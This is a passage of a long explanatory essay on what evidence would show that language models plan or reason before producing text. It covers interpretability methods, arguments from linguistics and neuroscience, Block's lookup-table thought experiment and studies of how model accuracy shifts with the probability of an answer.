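# What evidence would show that a language model thinks before it writes

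## What the question asks and how a language model produces a word

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people disagree about how they produce their sentences. Some think the sentences come from something that works like thought, such as a plan, a picture of a situation or a chain of inferences, while others think they come from statistics about which words tend to follow which.

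The disagreement can be about a single short word. Given the opening "Someone who handles financial records is", a capable model writes "an" and then "accountant". English chooses between "a" and "an" by the sound that comes next, but the model writes "an" before it writes the noun. Two different processes could produce this same text. The network may already have selected "accountant" and matched the article to it, or it may have learned only that "an" is common after phrases about financial records, with "accountant" then following from "an".

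The example comes from Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). An older project on OpenAI's GPT-2, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, started from the same puzzle but did not fully solve it. In a sample of about 10 million tokens (words or parts of words), "an" occurred 12,000 times and the model ranked it first only 1,500 times, perhaps because smaller models tend to predict the more common "a". That count is weak evidence, because the words before "an" usually allow many continuations, so even an ideal predictor would seldom rank it first.

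### From text to the next word

A language model first splits the input text into tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn revises these vectors. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an internal state, or activation.

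Two components in each layer revise the vectors. The first, attention, lets a position draw information only from itself and earlier positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the vector for "it" can take up information about "class". A small network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each position separately.

After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. One run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. The system picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

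Each run of a model uses only the trained weights and the text so far, so the model has no separate memory that carries over from one word to the next. It can still keep to a plan, because later positions can use the internal states computed at earlier ones. Attention only reaches backwards, so adding words doesn't change those earlier states, and each run reproduces them. In practice, systems store the parts they need instead of recomputing them.

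Pretraining adjusts the weights to improve next-token prediction, often over trillions of words. Further training on sample conversations and on human rankings of answers then turns the model into a chatbot, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Both sides accept all of this but disagree about what the layers compute to produce the probabilities.

### Two hypotheses and what each predicts

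According to the surface hypothesis, the network produces text using only regularities among word forms. It has no general representation of what the words are about and no goal beyond the next token. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) hold a version of this view in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*. They argue that language models rely mainly on which words occur together, and so fail to form consistent representations of the things a text mentions. The hypothesis can still allow for models that produce new text. Millière and Buckner point out that models write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and they describe a more careful sceptic, who holds that models succeed by interpolating between memorised examples and become unreliable when a task differs too much from those examples.

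The higher-order hypothesis says that a model's internal processing represents a situation, a goal or an intermediate conclusion, can use that representation in many tasks, and shapes the words that follow. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes a disposition to produce "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", which works only for those words, from the rule that takes one from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", which works whatever P and Q are about. A surface modeller could have a huge number of dispositions like the one for "cat" and nothing like the rule.

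In the accountant example, suppose researchers find an internal state at "is" that stands for "accountant", and erase it. If the model chose the article based on a noun it already represented, "an" should become less likely relative to "a" (broadly what Hanna and Ameisen found), whereas if the article came straight from the words on the page, the probability of "an" should stay the same. Rewording the prompt is a weaker test, because nobody knows quite how far the learned regularities reach. If the same job is described in terms that rarely appear near "an accountant", a model that relies on surface patterns should start to make errors that a planning model would not.

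Rhyming verse offers the same contrast over a longer distance. Anthropic researchers studied how their model Claude follows "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". They expected Claude to write word by word without much forethought, in which case the rhyme should matter only near the end of the line. If Claude plans instead, it should already have candidates for the last word when the line begins, and these should already be influencing what it writes.

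A network could also fit neither hypothesis. It might use a bag of heuristics, many narrow rules that together give right answers on familiar inputs without one general procedure. Some of those rules might well track more than word forms. So evidence against one hypothesis doesn't necessarily support the other.

Whether a model has conscious experiences is a different question from whether it carries out any of these processes. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face article on Anthropic's more recent research, says that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

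### Four claims under one name

The term "higher-order" covers at least four claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the model's internal states represent the world, that it plans before it produces words, that it uses the same representations for many tasks, and that this process is separate from the mechanisms that produce fluent text.

A network can represent a world without planning ahead. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on records of moves in the board game Othello. They can read a map of the board from its internal states, and when they edit a square on that map, the network predicts moves that fit the edited board. Yet Millière and Buckner see no evidence that the network plays out future moves to find a good one.

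Planning does not require content about the world. For example, a network that selects an ending early to rhyme with "fright" has made a plan about the sounds of words.

Hanna and Ameisen use "latent planning" only for a representation of a future word or idea that both causes the model to produce it and shapes the words before it. This definition requires more than predictable next words. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may well represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", but "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so the early answer has not shaped the words before it. The article in "an accountant" is a better test because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun.

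Planning in one task also doesn't imply a general ability to plan. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning develops task by task in the Qwen-3 family of open models. A model may choose an article to fit the noun that will follow, but still not plan a line of verse around its rhyme.

Separateness from fluency is a different property from flexible use. A representation could serve a hundred tasks and still be so entangled with grammar that removing it would wreck the model's sentences. An arithmetic routine could be removed without harming the prose, yet be useful only for sums. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) starts from a contrast in the human brain between activity that people can describe and use deliberately, such as a plan of where to shop, and the automatic processing that adjusts their posture. Applied to a language model, that contrast combines the claims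 about flexible use and separateness, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### Before the next word, or before the answer

What "thought precedes language" means depends on how much text it covers. Within one forward pass, it means that some layer represents an intermediate conclusion, or a word that will appear later, before the last layer produces the next token. The network's fixed number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass.

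Over a long answer, a model can use its own text to carry results from one pass to the next. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and every token of it goes back in as input. This lets them solve serial problems, where each step depends on the one before, that no single pass could handle. Much of what might be called thinking then happens in the written text. For these models, the claim that thought comes first becomes the claim that the written reasoning produces the answer, which may also be false. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a written trace can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right, and that models sometimes do better after training on nonsensical traces.

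Evidence that a model plans within a single pass does not show that it reasons through the text it writes, or vice versa. A model might solve a puzzle only by writing out the steps, with no pass computing anything beyond the next token. Or it might compute the answer within a pass and then write a chain of thought that does not affect that answer.

Some experimental systems fall in between. Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes Coconut, a GPT-2 that Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta modified to feed its final internal state straight back in as input instead of converting it into a token. On one logic test, Coconut matched a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning (98.8% for both) while using about a tenth of the tokens. On elementary mathematics it did worse, 34% against 43%. These results suggest that intermediate steps need not be words,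 at least in a network trained to do without them, but they are not evidence about what ordinary models do between words.

### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers cannot tell from the finished text which of the two accounts of "an" is correct, so they read or change the network's internal states.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to recover a chosen property from a model's internal states. To test for grammatical number, they collect the states a model produces on phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", train the classifier to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and check it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far ahead, even though the task requires no planning.

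An intervention changes a state and records what happens to the output. Ablation, the bluntest kind, removes part or all of what a state carries. When researchers erased the information about number from a model's states, its verbs agreed with their subjects less well, so the model had been using that information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to interpret ablation results carefully. Setting a state to zero destroys everything it carried, not only the information being studied. Other components may also compensate for a missing one, making up about 70% of the loss in one study they cite, so removing an important component may have only a small effect.

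Patching, a more selective method, copies a state from one run into another. In the GPT-2 project, the model gave "an" a probability of 64% after a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree. When "lemon" replaced "apple", it preferred "a". The researchers reran the lemon prompt with parts of the state copied in from the apple run, and copying a single neuron in layer 31 closed half the gap between the two runs. Copying from the intact run into the altered one, as here, tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

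Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts, so the fruit experiment can show what separates apples from lemons but not what makes the network write an article at all. Because "apple" was already in the prompt, a learned link from "apple" to "an" would explain the result without any plan. That explanation would not work for the accountant sentence, where the noun does not appear in the prompt.

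Steering adds a direction to a model's internal state. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen-3 models towards chosen words while the models continued short stories, and the larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase that fit the chosen word, such as "in the night". This shows what a model can do when steered, which may be more than it does without steering.

Reading a model's internal state can suggest a plan that changing the state does not confirm. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried both methods on rhyming couplets. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe could detect the coming rhyme at the line break. But patching the state there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other two models kept relying on the last word of the first line throughout.

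### How much a finding should count

How far a result should move an open-minded reader depends on how probable it would be if the model plans, compared with how probable it would be if the model does not. In the form of Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × P(result | planning) / P(result | no planning)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

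Imagine we think a model is as likely to plan as not, and it then writes a couplet that rhymes and makes sense. We might assume that a planning model would do this with probability 0.9, but a model without plans might do it nearly as often, say with probability 0.8. *What's the plan?* (2026) observes that limited planning is good enough for this task, and that fairly simple poetry generators have had success with it. With these numbers, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and the couplet raises our belief in planning from 50% to 53%.

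Now suppose researchers replace the internal state for "accountant" with one for "lawyer", and the article changes from "an" to "a" before any noun appears. Assume the probability of this change is 0.8 if the model plans and 0.05 if it doesn't. The ratio is 16, and belief that the model plans rises to 94%. A planning model is less likely to show this change than to rhyme the couplet, but the change is much stronger evidence of planning because a model without plans would hardly ever show it.

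A sceptic will dispute the 0.05. Perhaps the direction for "accountant" happens to lie close to the one for "an" and raises the score of "an" directly, without anything we would call a plan. If that makes the probability of the result without planning 0.4, the ratio falls to 2 and belief in planning reaches only 67%. Much of the argument over particular experiments is about how probable the result would be without planning.

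Failure to rhyme is also evidence. On the couplet figures, it lowers belief from 50% to 33%, a larger change than the increase after a success. Ten good couplets would raise belief to 76% if each were independent evidence, but a model that had memorised common rhyming pairs would produce all ten for the same reason, and an eleventh would add almost nothing.

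## The argument that modelling language is not modelling the world

Some critics argue that a network trained only to predict text can learn only about text. Before seeing any experiments, they therefore consider it very unlikely that such a network forms a plan or a picture of a situation. Their arguments draw on the theory of meaning, the engineering of prediction, brain scans and the way children form concepts, and a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

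### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The argument grew out of a blog post and a long Twitter quarrel in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the controversy.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus passes as B by praising it, because B usually praised such things. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot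 help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. The form of language is the marks and sounds themselves, while meaning is a relation between those forms and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone, in any quantity, does not determine that relation.

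Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". "A priori" signals that they think one can know this without testing any particular system.

Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will fail once the conversation turns to something new. They tried the bear message on GPT-2 and got no useful advice. A current chatbot does much better, since it has trained on many accounts of bears and sticks, while the octopus had only the messages of two islanders. Bender and Koller can answer that the chatbot is still an octopus, with more text to learn from. But then no reply, however good, would count against their argument, and the argument would give no reason to expect bad replies.

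Text is only form, but other writers point out that events in the world helped to produce its patterns, which the second premise leaves out. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a doctor's case notes, which record what happened to each patient whether or not the doctor understood why. A weak model can continue a note that begins with a bat farmer's cough by relying on the fact that "cough" and "fever" often appear together. The essay argues that to keep improving over many such cases, a network eventually has to build a theory of the disease. "Has to" is too strong, as a calculation with coins will show, but the notes do contain information about the disease that a good enough learner could extract.

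In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first premise. They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role, or how it relates to other concepts. Most of us can use the words "unicorn" and "plutonium" sensibly without having encountered either, because we know how they relate to horses, horns, bombs and reactors. On this account, whether a model has anything like the concept of plutonium depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill add that nobody can settle this by looking at the architecture, the training data or the training objective.

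Relations between concepts may not be quite enough to fix their meanings. If two subjects shared exactly the same pattern of relations, a purely relational account would give their concepts the same meanings, and nothing in a network trained only on text would distinguish them. Some contact with the world, through images for example, might distinguish them.

Bender and Koller's conclusion also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. Besides using human rankings, developers now reward written reasoning that ends in an answer a program can check. The researcher Abram Demski describes this practice in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the LessWrong author TsviBT. A reward for a correct sum provides information that the text of the sum does not, though a critic could fairly call this only slight contact with the world.

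The argument does not rule out planning, since even the octopus could choose the last word of a telegram first and then fit the earlier words to it.

### Predicting the wrong thing

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, objects to the prediction task itself. A model of the world, in his sense, predicts what will follow from the present state, including the effects of an action, so a machine can compare possible actions before taking one. Predicting text is a much easier problem, because the next token comes from a fixed list and a network can give every entry a probability. There is no such list for the next frame of a video, and most of the detail in that frame, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and irrelevant.

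In *Language and Thought*, the philosopher Rothschild (2024) quotes LeCun's lecture slides: "Generative prediction only works for text and other discrete modalities". LeCun's own designs predict only an abstract summary of what comes next. In LeCun's view, the success of generative prediction with text mostly shows that text is convenient to predict.

LeCun has also argued, in talks since 2023, that errors compound. Let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer off course for good. Then

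P(an answer of n tokens is correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 0.37 probability of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a probability of 0.00004. Chatbots regularly write correct answers longer than that, so either e is much smaller than 1% or the formula does not describe them. The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every token and that a model never recovers from an error. Neither assumption holds for a model that notices and corrects its mistakes, and a model that plans its ending probably has a lower risk of drifting.

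Rothschild starts from the same contrast between text and video but draws nearly the opposite lesson. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about 12 million. The message leaves out details such as the thief's coat and the colour of the lock, but keeps the one fact the owner cares about. Rothschild thinks that leaving out so much detail makes general inference feasible for a computer. This would explain why, when he wrote in 2024, the only AI systems that reasoned across many subjects had extensive training on language.

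He also says he would be proved wrong by, for example, a system trained on video alone, without any language, that continued new videos in ways that required good reasoning about causes, numbers and what people want. In a May 2026 note, he acknowledges that recent world models such as Meta's V-JEPA 2 would need discussion, but doubts that they change the basic argument.

LeCun could accept most of this. If text is a convenient summary of the world, people did the summarising and the network benefits from it. The remaining dispute is whether a network that learns from people's summaries ends up with a model of the world or a model of the summaries, and measuring the size of a message in bits can't settle it.

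### What training rewards and what it produces

Both the octopus argument and LeCun's objection rest on an inference from the task a network was trained on to what is inside it. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, rejects that inference. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is thinking about neither, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy.

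Alexander adds a closer comparison from predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. If that theory is right, learning to predict shaped human minds too, and few people would conclude that humans merely predict.

Alexander's example is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. As he describes it, the network represents its place in the line as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares that position with the expected length of the line. This is very different from looking up which token usually follows which. But line length is a fact about the page, so the study does not show that Claude represents anything the text is about.

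If the training task doesn't determine which mechanism a language model learns, it can neither rule out a world model nor guarantee one.

A small calculation shows what the task does reward. Suppose a machine contains one of two coins. One lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%, each is equally likely to be in the machine, and the coin never changes during a sequence. A forecaster sees only the results so far and has to give a probability for the next flip. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives

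P(80% coin | two heads) = 0.5 × 0.8² / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.941

P(third head) = 0.941 × 0.8 + 0.059 × 0.2 = 0.765

A cruder forecaster uses only a table of how often each pair of adjacent flips occurs. Over many sequences, half of all pairs begin with heads and 34% are two heads, so the table gives the probability of another head as 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68, which ignores the first flip. The table does worse after a head and then a tail, where the two results cancel out and the best forecast for heads is 0.5, but the table gives 0.32.

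Pretraining penalises a network more when it gave less probability to what came next. Over long sequences, the pair table's average penalty is 0.904 bits per flip, while a forecaster that works out which coin is in the machine gets close to 0.722, the lowest possible average. Training therefore pushes a network away from pair statistics and towards capturing the hidden cause. The case-notes argument relies on the same pressure, with a disease as the hidden cause.

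A table of how often each three-flip sequence occurs gives the same forecast. Three heads in a row occur 26% of the time and two heads in a row 34%, so after two heads the table gives a probability of heads of 0.26 / 0.34, or 0.765. Nothing in this table stands for a coin. A table with long enough entries will match the best forecast for any history, so accuracy alone does not show which mechanism produced a forecast.

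The mechanisms differ in how much they must store. The odds in favour of the 80% coin are 4 raised to the power of heads minus tails, so a forecaster that tracks the coin needs only one running number. A table that covers every history of 30 flips needs more than a billion rows, and most would stay empty because those exact sequences never came up in training. Text has vastly more possible histories, so a language model cannot store a complete table.

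A model that doesn't store the complete table could still use simple rules instead of tracking the coin. One such rule is "say 80% if most of the last five flips were heads, and otherwise say 20%". Its penalty is about 0.79 bits, much better than the pair table's, and it doesn't involve calculating how likely each coin is. Researchers might not be able to tell a large collection of such rules, or a bag of heuristics, from a forecaster that tracks the coin by looking at test scores. This is one reason they look for world models inside networks as well as testing their answers.

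### Language and thought in the human brain

Another argument starts from people. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that adults use language mainly to share thoughts, and do their thinking by other means. (This is the same Piantadosi who argues that language models capture aspects of meaning, so the two positions are evidently compatible.)

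Fedorenko and her co-authors base their case on the language network, a set of areas in the brain's left hemisphere that respond to spoken, written and signed language. These areas respond more to sentences than to lists of words, and more to words than to made-up strings such as "blunker", so they appear to handle both word meaning and sentence structure. If people think in language, the network should be active whenever they think, and severe damage to it should impair thought. The researchers review many cases of patients who have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar but can still do mathematics, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what another person believes.

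Logic was the obvious place to look for an exception, since an argument with premises and a conclusion closely resembles a piece of language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in two ways in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*.

They first scanned 29 healthy adults, locating each person's language network by comparing brain activity during sentences with that during lists of nonwords. Between 17 and 23 of the participants then did each reasoning task. In one, they saw one list of numbers turn into another (such as 5, 7 becoming 7, 5, 7) and had to work out the rule. In another, they judged syllogisms. An easy one went from "If the block is large, then it is not yellow" and "The block is large" to "The block is not yellow". A hard one combined the same first premise with "The block is yellow" to conclude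 that the block was not large. In the last, they had to find the odd one out among four geometric patterns. For each task, the researchers subtracted activity in an easier condition from that in a harder one.

| Task | Comparison | Change in the language network's signal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Sentences minus nonwords | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Number rules | Finding a rule minus applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
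| Syllogisms | Hard minus easy | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Patterns | Hard minus easy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Only the number task produced a reliable effect, and it was small. The syllogisms activated the language network strongly, as expected when people have to read them, but hard syllogisms activated it no more than easy ones.

The second part of the study tested two men, S.A. and G.S., who had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar and had trouble working out who did what in sentences like "The diver splashed the dolphin". S.A. nevertheless solved 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. solved 39 of 40, and neither man's score differed significantly from those of 40 people of similar age. On a standard test of pattern completion, they got 25 and 26 of 30 items right, roughly two standard deviations above the average for their ages.

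If the two can be weighed separately, the evidence from the patients seems stronger to me than the scans. The scans are compared by subtraction, which removes any linguistic step that easy and hard syllogisms need equally. Kean and colleagues also accept that the scanner might miss brief use of language.

The patients cannot have such a hidden step, because they have almost no grammar left. But there are only two of them, and they could not attempt the syllogisms, which are presented in words. Neither part of the study shows whether children need language to learn to reason.

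Reasoning did activate other parts of the brain. The number rules and the patterns engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The syllogisms engaged other frontal and parietal areas instead. So even people use more than one system outside language to think, and researchers who look for a single such system in a language model may be looking for something the human brain lacks.

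### From brains to language models

Benjamin Riley applied this research to AI in *Large Language Mistake*, an article for The Verge. He called language models "simply tools that emulate the communicative function of language", not the separate process of thinking. He argues, roughly, that people do not think with their language system, that a language model is a model of language, and that a language model therefore does not think.

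The conclusion also assumes that a network trained on text learns only the equivalent of what the human language network does, which brain scans can't show. *The Larger Language Mistake*, an essay written in reply, makes the related point that separate networks in the brain do not imply separate information. People use language to report their reasoning, so a text can preserve the structure of reasoning that took place outside the language network. We would have to study the model itself to find out whether it recovers that structure.

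The patients show that people can think without language, whereas the question about a chatbot is what it has besides fluent language. Fedorenko and colleagues also claim the reverse, that intact language doesn't guarantee intact thought, which is closer to what Riley needs. But that claim describes a brain with many specialised networks, in which the language network never had to perform the other networks' functions. It doesn't show what else a human language network would learn if it were trained by itself on trillions of words.

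Riley also points out that a person without language can still think and fall in love, while a language model without language is nothing. The reply is that a brain without any neural activity would also be nothing. It would be more informative to disable part of a trained model and check whether it can still write prose. Anthropic has tried this kind of ablation on Claude.

His other example is riding a bicycle, which people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Text surely leaves out much of this knowledge. That limits what a text-trained model can know about cycling, but it implies little about how the model processes what it does know.

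Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues drew a more careful conclusion from the same neuroscience in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They distinguish formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and regularities) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to use language in the world). In people, functional competence also draws on reasoning, general knowledge, awareness of the situation and understanding of other minds. They judged that the models of the time had largely mastered formal competence but were uneven in functional competence, often needing special training or outside tools.

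Rothschild imagines a "fluent idiot" that has only formal competence. Asked why different American states have different birds as mascots, it answers that birds build nests in many states. The answer is grammatical and roughly on topic, but useless. Real models do better. When Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg, it said that the roll would move towards the low side and might fall off. He offers this as an illustration, not as experimental evidence. The answer is also imperfect, since a roll standing on its flat end might well stay put.

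Rothschild uses "reasoning" to mean only that a system produces reasonable inferences, whatever happens inside it. His examples are therefore evidence against the claim that models have only formal competence, but they don't show whether a general process or a collection of heuristics produced the answers. Kean and colleagues say that the separation of language from logic might follow from the different demands of the two tasks or might be an accident of evolution, and they suggest that neural networks could now help to find out which.

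### Facts without the source of concepts

TsviBT grants language models much more than Bender and Koller do. On this view, models may well have the internal states that people use for grammar, for telling near-synonyms apart and for facts such as Baghdad being the capital of Iraq. But TsviBT argues that they lack the deeper processes that generate concepts, which matter most when someone does new science.

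*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) argues that two identical texts can come from different processes, and that a reader has reason to care which. A person who makes a claim can usually say what led to it, check it and come back next month with a better version. According to the essay, there is no such continuing investigation behind a model's text. But this claim is about what happens over weeks, and a model could lack any long-running inquiry and still plan a sentence.

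In the debate with Demski, TsviBT argues that language models do not form concepts the way children do. On this view, children work out the concept of a chair largely for themselves and then attach the word "chair" to it. As evidence, TsviBT says that models do badly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than people do.

Demski agreed that the models he had used showed both weaknesses, but doubted that they were fundamental. He cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models to roughly GPT-2's level of competence on about as much language as a person encounters. He also cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function. The models could sometimes write out the function's code, which was not in that training data. They had inferred a hidden rule from its effects, as the forecaster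 infers which coin is in the machine. TsviBT could reply that the models already knew how to program, so they may have selected a familiar kind of rule without forming a new concept.

It is hard to say what result would settle this. Readers commenting on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) asked for a test. TsviBT proposed removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training data and seeing whether the model could learn to answer questions about it from examples. TsviBT later called the proposal underspecified, and would not have been very surprised if an upcoming reasoning model passed. It's also unclear how much mathematics researchers would have to remove, since physicists worked with angular momentum long before anyone wrote down the cross product that textbooks now use to define it.

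TsviBT has since named other results that would count: a model producing many new mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, doing insightful science without help, or matching the performance of early-2025 models with 300 times less data. These are better tests because people can apply them to each new generation of models, although it takes a mathematician to judge whether a concept is interesting.

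### Which premises are empirical

Bender and Koller define meaning as requiring a link to a speaker's intentions. People can keep that definition, or prefer Piantadosi and Hill's account, whatever researchers find inside a network. Bender and Koller's premise about training data is empirical, and anyone who knows how developers trained a particular model can check it. How much text reveals about the world is also an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by subject, with case notes revealing more about a disease than travel writing does about balancing on a bicycle.

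LeCun's formula implies that accuracy should fall exponentially as answers get longer, which researchers can measure. His broader claim, that learning from text is a poor way to build a model of the world, depends on how text-trained systems compare with systems that learn from video, and that comparison changes as both improve.

Good empirical evidence supports the separation of language from logic in adult brains. Riley's argument, however, depends on an empirical premise about text-trained networks. To test it, researchers have to find out whether such a network contains states that track a situation or a goal, and whether those states affect what it writes. TsviBT's premise about concepts is also empirical, but it will be difficult to test until the two sides agree on what would count as a new concept.

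## What performance on tests can show

Tests are the easiest evidence to collect about whether a language model thinks, because anyone with access to a chatbot can give it a problem and mark the answer. But as with the coin forecasters, very different processes can produce the same answer, so a test is useful only if those processes would answer it differently.

### A machine that looks up its replies

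In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation about anything for an hour. Its programmers first list every hour-long conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep those replies consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the judge types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on.

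The machine always replies sensibly, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its internal processes. That dispute is about what "intelligent" means. Whoever is right, correct answers can't guarantee that a model has a higher-order process, because such a process is by definition inside the model.

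Right answers can still make a lookup table very improbable. Block considers the objection that his machine would be too big to build. Suppose there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, since he is arguing about a concept. A real network is far too small for such a list, since even a trillion weights of 16 bits each hold only 16 trillion bits. If it keeps giving good answers to problems that nobody has written down before, it must be computing at least some of them.

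A language model that does well on tests might still not be computing anything very general. Block also describes a machine smaller than a complete table of conversations, which combines some stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", Weizenbaum's program picked out the word "father" and responded with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of him. Block suggests that such a hybrid might do as well as most people, who tend to get bored and stop listening. The hybrid is close to a bag of heuristics, which is much harder to rule out than a complete table.

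### The same steps with a less likely answer

One way to detect heuristics is to keep the task the same and vary how probable the right answer is as text. A shift cipher, for example, moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, so a system that follows those steps should decode probable and improbable sentences equally well.

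McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was a probable sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was probable, but only 13% when it was improbable. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

They also varied how common the task was. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than one that shifts by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the common cipher, but it decoded the same sentence from the rare one as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent and has the right number of words, and its first four words have the right lengths. GPT-4 seems to have used some information from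 the cipher and filled in the rest with likely English.

Bayes' rule shows why this would happen:

P(sentence | cipher) ∝ P(sentence) × P(cipher | sentence)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If a system decodes perfectly, the last term is zero for every sentence except the right one, so the sentence's plausibility makes no difference. If its decoding is unreliable, several sentences remain possible and it tends to produce the most plausible one. The gap between 51% and 13% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 had no reliable decoding procedure. But to score even 13%, GPT-4 must have been getting some of the letters from the cipher, because word statistics alone would almost never produce a whole improbable sequence.

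A year later, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to write a chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It did almost equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks. For example, it made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", it did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order.

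A system can have a general procedure and still need more effort for a rare task. Most people can recite the alphabet backwards, but more slowly and with more mistakes than forwards. A large drop in accuracy when only the wording of the answer has changed counts more against the higher-order hypothesis. These percentages are for models from 2023 and 2024, and the test can be informative about newer models only if the tasks are hard enough for them to make mistakes.

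### Familiar problems with something changed

Researchers can also change the problem itself. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and his co-authors asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Both calculations take the same steps, but the Celsius formula is much more common on the internet.

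*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models on well-known puzzles that had been changed to make them trivial. Models often solved the original puzzle but failed the easier version. For example, a model might be asked how a farmer can cross a river with one goat in a boat that holds them both. If it starts ferrying a wolf and a cabbage, it has recognised the wording of a famous puzzle without taking in the situation described.

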